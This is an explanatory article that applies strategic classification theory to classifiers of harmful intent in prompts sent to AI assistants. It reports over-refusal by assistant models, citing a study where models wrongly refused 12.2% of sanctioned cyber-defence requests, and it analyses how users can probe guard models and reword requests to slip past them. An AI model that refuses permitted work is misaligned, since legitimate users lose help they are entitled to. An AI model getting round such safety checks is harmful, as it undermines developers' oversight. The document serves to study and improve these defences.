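# Strategic classification and performative prediction applied to classifiers of harmful intent in prompts

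## What a request-intent classifier is, and what it means to game one

A request-intent classifier is a model that reads a user's request to an AI assistant and outputs a judgement or score of whether the user intends harm. Developers use these classifiers to stop assistants from helping with harms such as fraud, malware and weapons, and publish them under names such as "guard model", "guardrail" or "safety classifier". The assistant is usually a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to write replies to users, and the classifier is often a smaller model of the same kind.

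A person blocked by a request-intent classifier can reword the request and try again. The requests that arrive after deployment therefore depend on the classifier, whereas most machine-learning theory assumes that a model receives the same sort of data in use as in training. Two bodies of theory drop that assumption. Strategic classification studies classifiers whose subjects can change their features, with some effort or expense, after learning how the classifier decides. Performative prediction studies models whose deployment shifts the data, by any mechanism. Both developed around problems such as loans, admissions and spam. How far their results apply to free text, where a new wording may take only a minute to type, depends a good deal on what a request classifier can observe.

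### Where the classifier sits, and what it learned from

The simplest place for a request-intent classifier is between the user and the assistant, where *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a guard released by Astroware AI in July 2026, operates. It takes only the text of the prompt as input. It returns a verdict (safe or unsafe), the policy category concerned, such as fraud or offensive cyber, and a confidence for that category. The application then decides whether to let the prompt through, block it, ask the user to clarify, or pass it to a larger model or a human reviewer.

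Other guards also check the assistant's reply. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* accepts a prompt, an optional image and an optional reply, and labels the user's side and the assistant's side separately. A guard on the output can wait for the finished text or run while the assistant is still writing. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the team behind the Qwen language models, describes a version for each. A user has to disguise the question to get past a guard on the input. If a guard also reads the output, the answer has to look harmless too, which is harder to arrange without making it less useful.

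The judgement can also happen inside the assistant. Some developers train a "probe", a small classifier that takes in the assistant's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing a prompt. *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026) points to deployments that combine such probes with an external guard. Developers can also train the assistant itself to refuse, with no separate classifier. According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI traditionally trained the models behind ChatGPT this way, to comply or refuse depending on the user's intent. In both arrangements, the user's wording still affects the judgement, because the prompt determines the activations.

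A guard's training labels determine what it treats as harmful. HaloGuard's corpus holds 1,259,451 prompts, of which 35.0% are harmful, 47.9% are harmless but close to something harmful, and 17.2% are plainly ordinary. The developers first wrote a policy document with 2,940 subcategories of harmful and harmless requests. A language model then wrote prompts to specification, imitating the style of real ones. In a single call, it produced a harmful prompt and a harmless twin with the same topic and similar vocabulary, "differing only in intent". The label on each prompt therefore records which instruction the generator was following, since no person with a good or bad intent wrote the prompt.

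Qwen3Guard's 1.19 million training samples include both prompts and replies, and combine human annotation with synthetic text. Its developers had several Qwen models vote on labels for the unlabelled samples. NVIDIA trained its guard model on about 86,000 samples labelled by people, automated methods and language models acting as judges. None of these labels were based on checking what a sender did with an answer.

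### Wording, content and intent

Discussions of harmful requests tend to conflate a request's wording, its content (the information or help it asks for), and the sender's intent (what they mean to do with that information or help). A classifier receives the wording and can infer the content from it with varying accuracy, but it cannot observe the intent.

A prompt's wording is an unreliable guide to its content. The Qwen team trained its guard on pairs with nearly identical wording but very different content, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that it would not treat the verb "make" as a sign of harm. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the reverse with two prompts that ask for the same technical details about a fireworks circuit, one phrased like an engineering exercise and the other as a blunt demand. OpenAI's o3, a model trained to refuse, answered the exercise in full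 and turned down the demand. This is only one pair, chosen by people arguing for a different method, but it clearly shows a model responding to wording rather than content.

Intent is the harder case. Ferrao and colleagues had people label difficult prompts for harm, including "What is an insult for someone with a hairy back?" Their dataset reasonably marks it "Completely Harmful" and gives the intent as "Get ways to insult someone". But a man might send that sentence while writing a self-mocking speech for his own birthday, and a schoolboy might send it because he wants to torment a classmate. Because the words and content are identical, any classifier that works only from the text must treat the two requests alike and get one of them wrong.

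Suppose that of 100 people who send the sentence, 70 are joking and 30 are cruel. A classifier makes 70 errors if it blocks the sentence and 30 if it allows it. Choosing at random falls in between on average, and more training data can't bring the number of errors below 30. Let q(x) be the share of people sending text x who mean harm. If both kinds of error count equally, the best possible classifier blocks x when q(x) exceeds one half, and it still errs on a share min(q(x), 1 − q(x)) of the people who send x. The average of this share over all requests is the lowest achievable error rate, which statisticians call the Bayes error. Adding the earlier conversation or the account's history to x can lower the Bayes error by separating some people who send the same sentence, though intent remains unobservable.

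All of this holds before anyone adapts. If malicious users then start sending sentences that benign users already send, which the theory calls pooling, the floor can rise.

Ferrao and colleagues told their six annotators to infer intent from the prompt alone and to assume nothing about the user's true motivation beyond what the text supports, so their "intent" labels measure what a reader can infer from the text. Agreement on whether prompts were harmful or safe had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The new labels contradicted those of the source dataset on 27.5% of prompts. These figures are weak evidence about everyday traffic because the researchers deliberately picked prompts to which a filter gave a harm probability between 0.35 and 0.65. They are more relevant to gamed traffic, since a user who rewords a prompt until the classifier allows it will tend to end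 up in that uncertain range.

In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) do find that people can agree on the intent a prompt conveys, but that can differ from what its sender wants. They built 115 sets of prompts, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of the same task, and human checkers accepted the assigned intent for 97.8% to 100% of them. Agreement was high partly because a judge model had already removed sets whose intent it could not classify as planned, but mainly because the prompts were written to make their purpose clear. A sender can also state a false purpose, for example by claiming to work in fraud prevention.

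One response is to stop classifying intent and judge the content of the answer, which a classifier can inspect. The revised policy from Yuan and colleagues judges replies by whether they would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, and OpenAI trained GPT-5 on that basis. Some guards that classify prompts have also moved partly away from intent. The instruction in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) defines a safe prompt as one that "does not request harmful, illegal, abusive, or dangerous actions", which does not mention the sender. But intent still matters. OpenAI's policy has the model disengage when a user announces a plan to do harm, even if the information is harmless in itself. And when both defenders and attackers can use the same knowledge, the harm done by a detailed answer depends on who receives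 it.

### Two errors, a threshold and a base rate

A false refusal occurs when the classifier blocks a benign request, and a missed misuse occurs when it lets a malicious one through. *UniGuard* (2026) adds that false refusals may fall unfairly on users whose language or context differs from the training data.

Most classifiers produce a score and block a prompt when its score is at or above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed misuse but increases false refusals. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold at 0.5 for its harm categories, while HaloGuard's developers leave it to the application, reasoning that a consumer chatbot and a research environment will need different settings.

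Qwen3Guard's scores depend heavily on where the line between safe and unsafe is drawn. It labels prompts safe, controversial or unsafe. Strict mode counts controversial prompts as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. Its developers report F1, a score that combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. Switching from strict to loose raises the largest version's F1 from 68.9 to 82.8 on ToxicChat, a test set of real user conversations, but lowers it from 91.4 to 76.0 on Aegis, another public test set. The model is the same in both modes, and the scores move in opposite directions because the two test sets differ in which prompts they label harmful. The headline average of 90.0 uses the better mode for each test set, which no deployed system can do.

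Error rates also mean little without the base rate, the share of all requests that are malicious. On seven public test sets, HaloGuard's developer measured a false-refusal rate of 4.3% and a missed-misuse rate of 9.5% for the smaller version. The developer argues that most of the apparent misses are mislabelled test items. That is plausible given how often Ferrao's annotators overturned existing labels, though the developer also benefits from the claim. The table below applies the two rates, taken at face value, to a million requests at three base rates. The 35% base rate is the harmful share of HaloGuard's training mix, and the other two are assumptions for illustration.

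| Base rate | Malicious requests caught | Missed misuses | False refusals | Share of blocked requests that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 316,750 | 33,250 | 27,950 | 91.9% |
| 1% | 9,050 | 950 | 42,570 | 17.5% |
| 0.1% | 905 | 95 | 42,957 | 2.1% |

By Bayes' rule, the malicious share of blocked requests is b(1 − m) / [b(1 − m) + (1 − b)f], where b is the base rate of malicious requests, f is the false-refusal rate and m is the missed-misuse rate. When b is small compared with f, the term (1 − b)f makes up most of the denominator.

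The bottom row is probably too pessimistic, because public test sets contain more delicate topics than ordinary traffic, which is full of homework and recipes. NVIDIA ran its guard on three sets of image questions that the company assumed were entirely harmless, and got false-refusal rates of 2.3%, 5.8% and 0.1%. So the rate depends heavily on which benign users are asking. But even at 0.1%, if one request in a thousand were malicious and the guard still missed 9.5% of those, it would block 999 innocent requests for every 905 malicious ones it caught. An operator therefore cannot just lower the threshold every time users find a new disguise, because that would block more innocent requests.

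### Gaming, and where the theory comes from

Gaming a request-intent classifier means changing a request so that its score falls below the threshold while the sender's aim stays the same. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people have a reason to target it. Users can learn where the threshold lies from refusals. They can also run as many private trials as they like on a guard like HaloGuard, whose weights anyone can download. *UniGuard* acknowledges the risk that adversaries can use a guard to study its decision boundaries.

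The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (Podimata, 2025) separates gaming from improvement. Someone who opens extra credit accounts before applying for a loan is gaming, because their score rises but they are no more likely to repay. Someone who studies harder before applying to a university is improving, because they become a better student. The difference depends on whether changing a feature also changes the true label. Rewording a request does not change the label, since the sender's intent stays the same however politely it is phrased. Changing the content is a mixed case. A malicious user who asks for something vaguer may get past the classifier, but he also gets less useful help, and that loss is part of his manipulation cost, along with the effort of rewording.

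Benign users also reword their prompts. When a classifier wrongly blocks a nurse's question about dosage, she can correct the mistake by adding that she works on a ward, but a poisoner can add the same claim.

The first formal models came from work on spam. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi and colleagues, 2004) treated filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who alters messages at a cost. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) modeled it as a Stackelberg game, in which the filter's owner commits to a filter and the sender, who can probe it, then responds. It also dropped the worst-case assumption that each side's gain is the other's loss, because a fraudster wants profit and has no interest in the provider's error rate as such. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt and colleagues, circulated in 2015 and published in 2016) studied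 people who incur a cost to look better to a classifier whose rule has been announced. According to Podimata, it proved that nearly optimal classifiers can be learned efficiently for one family of cost functions, but that learning can be impossible for general ones. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) used a distribution map, a function that gives the data that would result from deploying each possible model, without modeling how individuals reason.

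## Strategic classification: the theory of subjects who respond to the classifier

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave the theory the form that most later work uses. The paper starts from a finding that pupils do better at school when their parents own many books. A school could therefore admit pupils by the number of books at home, but parents who learned of the rule could fill their attics with books that nobody reads. Their children would be no better prepared, and the number of books would no longer be a good predictor of how well pupils do.

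### The game and the best response

Hardt and colleagues call the two players Jury and Contestant. Every member of a population has features x and a true label h(x), which is +1 for qualified people and −1 for unqualified ones. A cost function c(x, y) gives the price of showing features y when one's real features are x, and both players know it. The game runs as follows:

1. Jury publishes a rule f, which assigns +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to every possible set of features.
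2. Contestant, who has seen f, chooses the features Δ(x) that a person with real features x will show.
3. Jury applies f to Δ(x).

Jury's payoff is the share of people for whom f(Δ(x)) equals h(x), so accuracy is measured against the label each person had at the start. Contestant's payoff is the average of f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x)). Contestant represents the whole population, but each person's payoff depends only on their own move, so the result is the same as if everyone acted alone.

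Acceptance is worth +1 and rejection −1, so going from rejection to acceptance is a gain of 2. Someone whose real features x already pass keeps them. Someone whose features fail finds the lowest-cost features that pass, and switches to them if the cost is less than 2. At a cost of exactly 2 he gains nothing and stays put. A person is therefore accepted exactly when some accepted y has c(x, y) < 2. The limit depends on the choice of labels and would be 1 if they were 0 and 1, but in either case the decision depends on the cost relative to the gain.

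For any given rule, gaming hurts Jury only when unqualified people do it, since Jury wants to accept a qualified person even if he games his way in. Hardt and colleagues define the strategic maximum as the best accuracy Jury can reach once everyone has responded to the rule. They also define a more realistic version of the game in which Jury knows the cost function but not the labels, and has to learn from a sample of people whose real features and labels it can see.

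The order of moves is a modelling choice. In their work on spam, Brückner and Scheffer argued for the Stackelberg order, in which the filter's owner moves first. If both sides moved simultaneously, the natural solution would be a Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves where neither side gains by changing only its own. The filter's owner can rely on that solution only if there is exactly one equilibrium, the spammer plays his part in it, and the spammer knows nothing about the filter when he writes his messages. A spammer who can send test messages to the filter breaks the last condition, and the Stackelberg order allows for such probing.

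### A worked example: raising the bar

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives a small example in which Jury can recover everything it would otherwise lose to gaming. People have scores from 1 to 100, and those with 50 or more are qualified. Moving up costs one third per point, and moving down is free. Acceptance is worth 1, so a person will move up two points, which costs two thirds, but not three, which costs exactly 1.

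A threshold of 50 would be perfect if nobody gamed it, but gaming lets in people with 48 and 49. The table shows the results at 50 and at the next three thresholds.

| Published threshold | Who moves up to it, and the price | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 (two thirds), 49 (one third) | 48 and 49 get in |
| 51 | 49 (two thirds), 50 (one third) | 49 gets in |
| 52 | 50 (two thirds), 51 (one third) | none |
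| 53 | 51 (two thirds), 52 (one third) | 50 stays out |

At a threshold of 52, the strongest unqualified person would have to spend 1 to be accepted and doesn't try, while the weakest qualified person spends two thirds and is accepted. Jury has raised the threshold by just as much as people are willing to move.

The people with scores of 50 and 51 have to spend effort to pass, even though they were already qualified and Jury could have recognised them from their real scores. Braverman and Garg call the total of such effort the cost of strategy. With one person at each score, it comes to 1, the value of one acceptance. They define a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus the average of this cost over the population. A threshold of 52 has an efficiency of 0.99. A threshold of 50 has an efficiency of 0.98, because two unqualified people get in, though no qualified person has to spend effort.

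Raising the cutoff also requires a scale with higher scores available. If the scale stopped at 51, Jury could do no better than the single error in the second row. Braverman and Garg give a more extreme example with only two scores, 1 and 2, each held by half the population. Only those with a 2 are qualified, and moving from 1 to 2 costs half of what acceptance is worth. If the rule accepts 2, everyone shows a 2. Every fixed rule therefore accepts everyone or rejects everyone, and is right about half of them. The same happens whenever people can move between unqualified and qualified scores at no cost, however long the scale is.

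### Separable costs and the threshold theorem

Real features are rarely a single score. Hardt and colleagues show that for one broad family of costs, the problem reduces to a single score anyway. They call a cost function separable if it has the form

c(x, y) = max(0, c2(y) − c1(x)),

where c1 and c2 give each set of features a number, and every value that c1 takes is also a value of c2, so that everyone has at least one free option. In the simplest case the two functions are the same and the number is the price of being in a given state, however one got there. A family with 50 books that wants to show 100 pays for the extra 50. Braverman and Garg's scores fit too, with c1 and c2 both equal to a third of the score.

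The theorem is that under separable costs, Jury loses nothing by using a threshold on c2. The proof takes a few lines:

1. Take any rule f at all, and let s be the lowest value of c2 among the features that f accepts.
2. A person with features x gets in if some accepted y costs less than 2. The maximum with 0 makes no difference to whether a cost is below 2, so the condition is c2(y) − c1(x) < 2 for some accepted y.
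3. The cheapest accepted features have c2 equal to s. So x gets in exactly when c1(x) > s − 2.
4. Now replace f with a rule that accepts everything with c2 of at least s. Its lowest accepted value is again s, so exactly the same people get in, and its accuracy is the same.

After gaming, the outcome depends on f only through s. However elaborate the rule, it admits everyone whose c1 is above some threshold.

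Hardt and colleagues illustrate the result with linear costs, where each feature has a set cost per unit of change, so some combinations of changes cost nothing. If two people differ only by such a combination, any accepted point that one can reach is open to the other at the same cost, so no fixed rule can accept one and reject the other.

Suppose a lender requires savings of 10 and a polite covering letter. Savings are hard to increase, but anyone can change the tone of a letter with no effort. Two applicants each have savings of 9, and one of them has written a rude letter. Both raise their savings by 1, and the one with the rude letter also rewrites it. Both qualify with the same effort, so the politeness requirement has excluded nobody.

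This holds even if tone is by far the better predictor. Say that, among people who have no reason to pretend, the best rule based on tone is right about 95% of applicants and the best rule based on savings about 70%. Once the lender publishes a rule, 70% is the most it can achieve. The information in the letters survives only as long as the lender makes no use of it. (Braverman and Garg show that a rule which accepts some people by lot can sometimes separate people whom no fixed rule can.)

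The theorem also shows that the strategic maximum equals the accuracy of the best threshold on c1 when applied to people's original features. In the example of the 100 scores, raising the bar works because the qualified people have higher scores and so are closer to the bar. If unqualified people could reach the accepted region as easily as qualified ones, no choice of s would separate them.

### Learning the rule from examples

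The learning algorithm is short because only one number is left to find. It takes m labelled examples of people's original features and a description of c1 and c2.

1. For each example, compute c1(x), then find the largest value of c2 that lies between c1(x) and c1(x) + 2. This is the highest threshold that the person could still afford to reach. Add one more candidate, infinity, which rejects everyone.
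2. For each candidate threshold s, predict who would get in after gaming, namely everyone with c1 of at least s − 2, and count how many of these predictions disagree with the labels.
3. Publish the candidate with the fewest disagreements, as a threshold on c2.

Trying other thresholds is unnecessary, because the count changes only when a person in the sample comes into reach or drops out of it, and the candidates cover every such change.

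In a sample of six people with whole-number scores, each added point costs 0.8 and acceptance is again worth 2, so people can raise their scores by up to two points. Those with 50, 51 and 60 are qualified, and those with 41, 46 and 53 are not. The candidate thresholds are each person's score plus 2. A threshold of 43 would accept everyone and make three errors. A threshold of 48 makes two errors, and 52 makes only one, accepting the unqualified person with 53, who passes without raising their score. The thresholds of 53, 55 and 62 make two, three and two errors, and rejecting everyone makes three. The algorithm therefore publishes 52. A learner that ignored gaming would have set the threshold somewhere between 47 and 50. If it had chosen 50, people with 48 and 49 would have raised their scores to 50 and been accepted once the rule was published.

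The true label can depend on the features in any way, including ways that no efficient algorithm could learn in the ordinary setting. Hardt and colleagues find this surprising, and explain that Contestant's moves smooth out the difficulty. But the algorithm gets close only to the strategic maximum, which may be low when the true label is complicated, because a threshold on c1 is a crude classifier.

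As for how much data it takes, Hardt and colleagues guarantee an accuracy within ε of the strategic maximum, with probability at least 1 − δ, once

2√(ln(m + 1)/m) + √(ln(2/δ)/(8m)) ≤ ε/8.

The guarantee requires about 400,000 examples to be within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, and about 1.75 million to be within five. These numbers are upper limits from a proof with generous constants, and finding one threshold normally takes far fewer. A stronger version of the guarantee covers a data owner who reuses one sample for many targets, such as a school that first predicts grades and later looks for basketball players. It requires more examples, and how many more depends on how varied the targets are.

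### Costs without this structure

Many costs are not separable. Hardt and colleagues extend the algorithm to costs that are the minimum of several separable ones, as when a person has several ways to change and picks the one with the lowest cost. The best rule requires people to pass several thresholds at once, one for each separable cost. The algorithm tries every combination of thresholds, so with 1,000 examples, two costs mean about a million combinations and five costs about 10^15. Any cost function on a finite population is the minimum of enough separable ones, but the number needed can be as large as the square of the population size, so the method is useless in general.

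They then prove that the problem is hard for general costs. The result concerns metrics, which are costs that are the same in both directions and never lower for a detour than for the direct move. For a population of size |X| and any constant η above 0, computing the strategic maximum to within 1/|X|^η is NP-hard, even for a Jury that knows everyone's label. An efficient algorithm would therefore also give efficient solutions to thousands of other problems for which computer scientists have found none and expect none.

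The proof encodes 3SAT, a problem known to be hard, as a population. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three simple conditions, and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false values meets at least one condition in every clause. Every move in the population has a cost of either 1.5, which is low enough to be worth making for acceptance, or 2.5, which is too high. Each pair of clauses has a group of qualified people. Jury can't accept their original features, because a huge unqualified group would move there too. It has to accept a neighbouring point they can move to, which represents two compatible conditions, one from each clause. But accepting that point also lets in unqualified people attached to those two conditions. Hardt and colleagues set the group sizes so that Jury does appreciably better than rejecting everyone only if it can accept the qualified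 group for every pair while using a single condition per clause, which is possible exactly when the formula has a solution.

So no fast, general-purpose method will find a nearly perfect answer for every metric, unless P = NP. The theorem doesn't rule out a fast method that stays within some fixed margin, such as one percentage point, because the precision it concerns gets finer as the population grows. It also doesn't show that the metrics that arise in practice are hard. The metric in the proof is highly artificial, and the number of separable costs needed to build it grows in proportion to the population. The theorem is about computing time, so it gives no reason to think that good rules don't exist or that learning them takes too much data.

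Brückner and Scheffer had faced a related problem. Their game is a bilevel programme, an optimisation problem with another one inside it, and even linear bilevel programmes are NP-hard to solve. They restricted themselves to smooth losses and to costs that grow with the square of the distance moved, for which standard software finds at least a local optimum.

Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*, studied linear rules, which weigh the features and compare the total with a threshold. They found that when a given change costs everybody the same, the difficulty of finding the rule with the fewest training errors also depends on people's preferences. If every unqualified person wants acceptance more than any qualified person does, an algorithm can find that rule in polynomial time. If preferences can follow any pattern, the problem is NP-hard.

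### Sample sizes and mistakes in later theory

Learning theorists usually measure how much data a family of rules needs by its VC dimension, the largest number of points the family can label in every possible way. A family with a high VC dimension can also fit noise, so choosing a good rule from it takes more data. Sundaram and colleagues define a strategic version, which applies the same measure to the labels the family produces after everyone has made their best response. If this strategic dimension is d, a sample size proportional to (d + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough.

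For separable costs, the strategic VC dimension is at most 2 for any family of rules. This fits the threshold theorem, since a family that gaming has reduced to thresholds can't produce many patterns of labels. For linear rules on n features, the dimension is at most n + 1, the same as without gaming, if a given change costs everyone the same. If the cost of a change can vary arbitrarily from person to person, the dimension is infinite even with two features, and the guarantee no longer holds.

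Gaming can also make a simple family of classifiers more complex when everyone has the same cost function. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) reports that outside the linear case, complexity generally stays the same or increases. In *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*, Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026) build a family of classifiers on a line that has VC dimension 1 but infinite strategic VC dimension when everyone can move the same fixed distance.

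A finite version of their construction has one rule for each subset of the numbers 1 to n. The rule for {1, 3} accepts only the points 1.101 and 3.101, and the offset 0.101 is a code unique to that subset. No two rules accept the same point, so the family can't label even two points in every possible way. This changes when people can move by up to a third. People at 1⅓, 2⅓, 3⅓ and so on can each reach an accepted point just above the whole number below them, whatever its offset. The rule for {1, 3} then admits only the first and third person, and since every subset has a rule, the family can label these n people in every possible way.

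Nobody would design a classifier like this. Filmus and colleagues prove that the problem does not arise if formulas using arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms can describe both the rules and the possible moves. This condition covers most standard distances and neural networks with the usual components. The amount of data needed then depends on the number of parameters in the formulas.

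Other work replaces distances with a manipulation graph, a list of which features a person can change into which others. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) shows that if each starting point allows at most k moves, any family of classifiers that is learnable without gaming stays learnable with it, and the required sample grows only by a factor of about log k.

The number of possible moves matters much more when the learner classifies people one at a time, correcting its rule as it goes and seeing only the features they choose to show. When subjects are not strategic, a learner can follow the majority vote of all the rules that have made no error so far. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of those rules, so with a million rules, one of them perfect, the learner makes at most about 20 mistakes. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum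 and Yang, 2024) shows that when subjects are strategic, this method can make a mistake in every round.

A small example shows why. A central point is connected to k outer points, and each of k rules accepts a different single outer point. One of the rules is correct. A person at the centre can move to any outer point, so every rule would accept them, and they are qualified. But only one rule accepts each outer point, so the majority vote rejects every point and wrongly rejects the person at the centre. All k rules would have classified this person correctly, so the learner can't eliminate any rule, and it makes the same mistake on the next person at the centre.

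No other deterministic learner does well here either. If it accepts an outer point, the next person may be an unqualified one from that point, and this mistake eliminates one rule. If it accepts the centre, an unqualified person can move there from any outer point, and the learner observes only that he arrived at the centre. Each mistake eliminates at most one rule, so the learner can make k − 1 mistakes. Ahmadi and colleagues prove this lower bound and give an algorithm whose number of mistakes stays within a constant multiple of k ln N, where N is the number of rules. With a million rules and 1,000 possible moves, k ln N is about 14,000.

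Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, prove that over a long enough run, choosing rules at random doesn't reduce mistakes below this lower bound. They get a better result for the harder-looking case in which no rule in the family is perfect. Their regret, the number of mistakes beyond those the best fixed rule would have made, is of order √(T log N) over T rounds, the same as in learning without gaming. With a million rules and 10,000 rounds, the formula gives about 370, against about 2,200 for the best earlier bound, leaving constants aside. This result requires the learner to know the manipulation graph. Hutton and colleagues cite an impossibility result showing that without this knowledge, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of rules, which is a million in this example.

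### What the model takes for granted

The guarantees depend on knowing what manipulation costs. In Braverman and Garg's example, suppose each point costs a fifth of what acceptance is worth instead of a third, so that people can climb four points. A threshold of 52 then lets in people with 48 and 49. If each point costs as much as acceptance is worth, nobody moves, and the same threshold shuts out people with 50 and 51, whom the original threshold of 50 would have correctly accepted. According to Podimata, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024) show that a learner who commits to one assumed cost has no useful guarantee unless the assumption is exactly right. They instead prepare for the worst case across a range of costs. But when Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on review spam with deliberately wrong costs, it still beat a standard classifier.

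The basic model also assumes that everyone values acceptance equally. Sundaram and colleagues drop this assumption and allow for people who would rather receive a negative label, such as workers without paid leave who feared losing income if they took a COVID-19 test. Raising the threshold can fail when people have unequal stakes. If the example also includes a person with a score of 45 to whom acceptance is worth 3, he is willing to climb up to eight points and so passes a threshold of 52. Only a threshold of 54 or more keeps him out, but that also excludes the qualified people with scores of 50 and 51, to whom acceptance is worth 1.

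In most of this work, the subjects are assumed to know the rule exactly. Podimata calls this assumption far from true in practice but useful for working out what is possible in the worst case. Hardt and colleagues chose it because they consider secrecy fragile, since information leaks and outsiders can learn a good deal from the classifier's decisions. A separate literature studies whether hiding the rule can help.

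The theory also assumes that subjects respond rationally, including the qualified ones. A threshold of 52 is perfect only if the people with 50 and 51 game it. If they don't know that they need to, or find it distasteful, the rule rejects them. It then makes as many errors as the naive threshold of 50, and all of them are rejections of qualified people. Podimata, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2021) found the standard algorithms brittle when subjects depart from exact best responses. Other researchers have studied subjects who misjudge how much each feature counts and so overshoot or undershoot the threshold. Some results are more robust, including one by Chen and colleagues (2020) that assumes only a limit on how far people move, whatever their reasons.

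Both Hardt et al. and Sundaram et al. train on features that people have not yet altered. An operator can collect such data before launching a rule, but afterwards mostly sees what people have chosen to show. Retraining on that later data is a separate problem.

Finally, the model treats every change as gaming, which does not change the true label, and never as improvement, which can. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) proves that when moves can change the label, a finite strategic VC dimension no longer guarantees that a learner can find a good rule. But it also gives an example in which the error is much lower than under pure gaming, because some people who move to the accepted side become qualified by doing so.

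## What the theory predicts when the features are the words of a prompt

Wording is among the easiest to change of the features that strategic classification deals with, since a prompt can be reworded in a few seconds, whereas savings take years to build up. The arguments and numbers below apply the definitions of Hardt and colleagues to prompts. Except for those credited to a named paper, they are new derivations, not published results.

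### Requests as features

The assistant's operator plays Jury, and its users play Contestant. A user's original features are the text x he would write if there were no classifier, and his label is his intent. He may send a different text y instead. Acceptance means that the assistant answers.

Let v be what a full answer to x is worth to him, and let a refusal be worth nothing. The answer to an accepted text y is worth w(y) to him, and finding and writing y takes effort e(y). His manipulation cost is then

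c(x, y) = [v − w(y)] + e(y),

which is the usefulness he loses plus the effort he spends. He adapts only if this is less than v, the gain from acceptance, and that condition simplifies to w(y) > e(y).

Hardt and colleagues used a similar cost in their experiment on review spam. A spammer can get a message past a filter by removing the link to malware, but the message is then useless to the spammer. With prompts, however, v and w(y) differ from person to person, and can differ even between a benign and a malicious user who start from the same sentence.

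### When rewording is free

Suppose that a question can be worded in many ways, that every wording gets the same answer, and that switching between them takes no effort. If a rule accepts at least one wording, everyone who adapts will use it and get the answer, so the rule is right only about the benign users, while a rule that accepts no wording is right only about the malicious ones. Any rule's accuracy on that question is therefore at most the larger of the benign and malicious shares. The argument is the same as the one about polite covering letters, except that here the entire wording can be changed without effort.

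The argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so a larger model or more training data won't raise the limit. The limit applies only to telling apart people who ask for the same content. A classifier that can recognise the same content under any wording can still refuse some content to everyone and allow the rest, but it can't give hobbyists the details of a fireworks circuit while withholding them from arsonists.

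In a hypothetical set of 1,000 requests, 10 are malicious. On data collected before anyone adapts, a classifier catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly refuses 20 of the 990 benign requests. The table shows what happens when rewording takes no effort.

| Who rewords | Malicious requests caught | False refusals | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 9 | 20 | 97.9% |
| Malicious users only | 0 | 20 | 97.0% |
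| Everyone | 0 | 0 | 99.0% |

Once the malicious users reword, the classifier catches none of them and still refuses the 20 benign users who don't. In the last row it might as well not exist, and its accuracy equals the benign share, as the limit predicts. (Accuracy is a poor guide here, since accepting everyone would also have beaten the classifier before any gaming.)

Before this pooling of malicious and benign users, 9 of the 29 refused requests (31%) were malicious, but now none are. An operator who reads the refused requests to look for misuse will find only benign ones, and may wrongly conclude that hardly anyone is misusing the assistant.

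Even partial pooling limits how many malicious requests a classifier can catch. Suppose that 5% of benign users naturally write the way malicious users have learned to write, so that the two groups' texts follow the same distribution. Any rule that uses only the text and refuses some share of the malicious requests must refuse the same share of requests from that 5%. If the operator will accept false refusals for at most 1% of benign users, the rule can catch at most 20% of malicious requests.

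*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) proves the general form of this limit for a related problem, in which someone uses many accounts to collect a model's answers and train a copy. If a benign group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears with probability π, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of at most α detects the campaign with probability at most α/π. This is because the monitor flags the benign group as often as it flags the campaign, so detecting the campaign with probability p produces false alarms at a rate of at least πp.

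### When only malicious users adapt

The second row of the table is probably more realistic than the third. Dong, Roth and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, based their model on this one-sided case, in which people with a bad label choose their best response and everyone else sends their features unchanged. They wanted to avoid a spam filter that is accurate only if honest people game it too, as with the threshold of 52 in Braverman and Garg's example.

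Honest users of assistants may not know which word caused a refusal, or that rewording would help. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) covers 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned cyber defence competition, so every refusal in it was a false one. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. They refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of equivalent prompts without them, and the gap persisted even when users said they were authorised. Attackers who learn of this pattern can drop the words, and defenders who keep using the ordinary vocabulary of their trade will then make up a growing share of the people refused for it.

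When rewording takes no effort and only malicious users do it, all remaining refusals are false. A stricter threshold then adds false refusals without stopping any malicious users, as long as one wording still gets the full answer.

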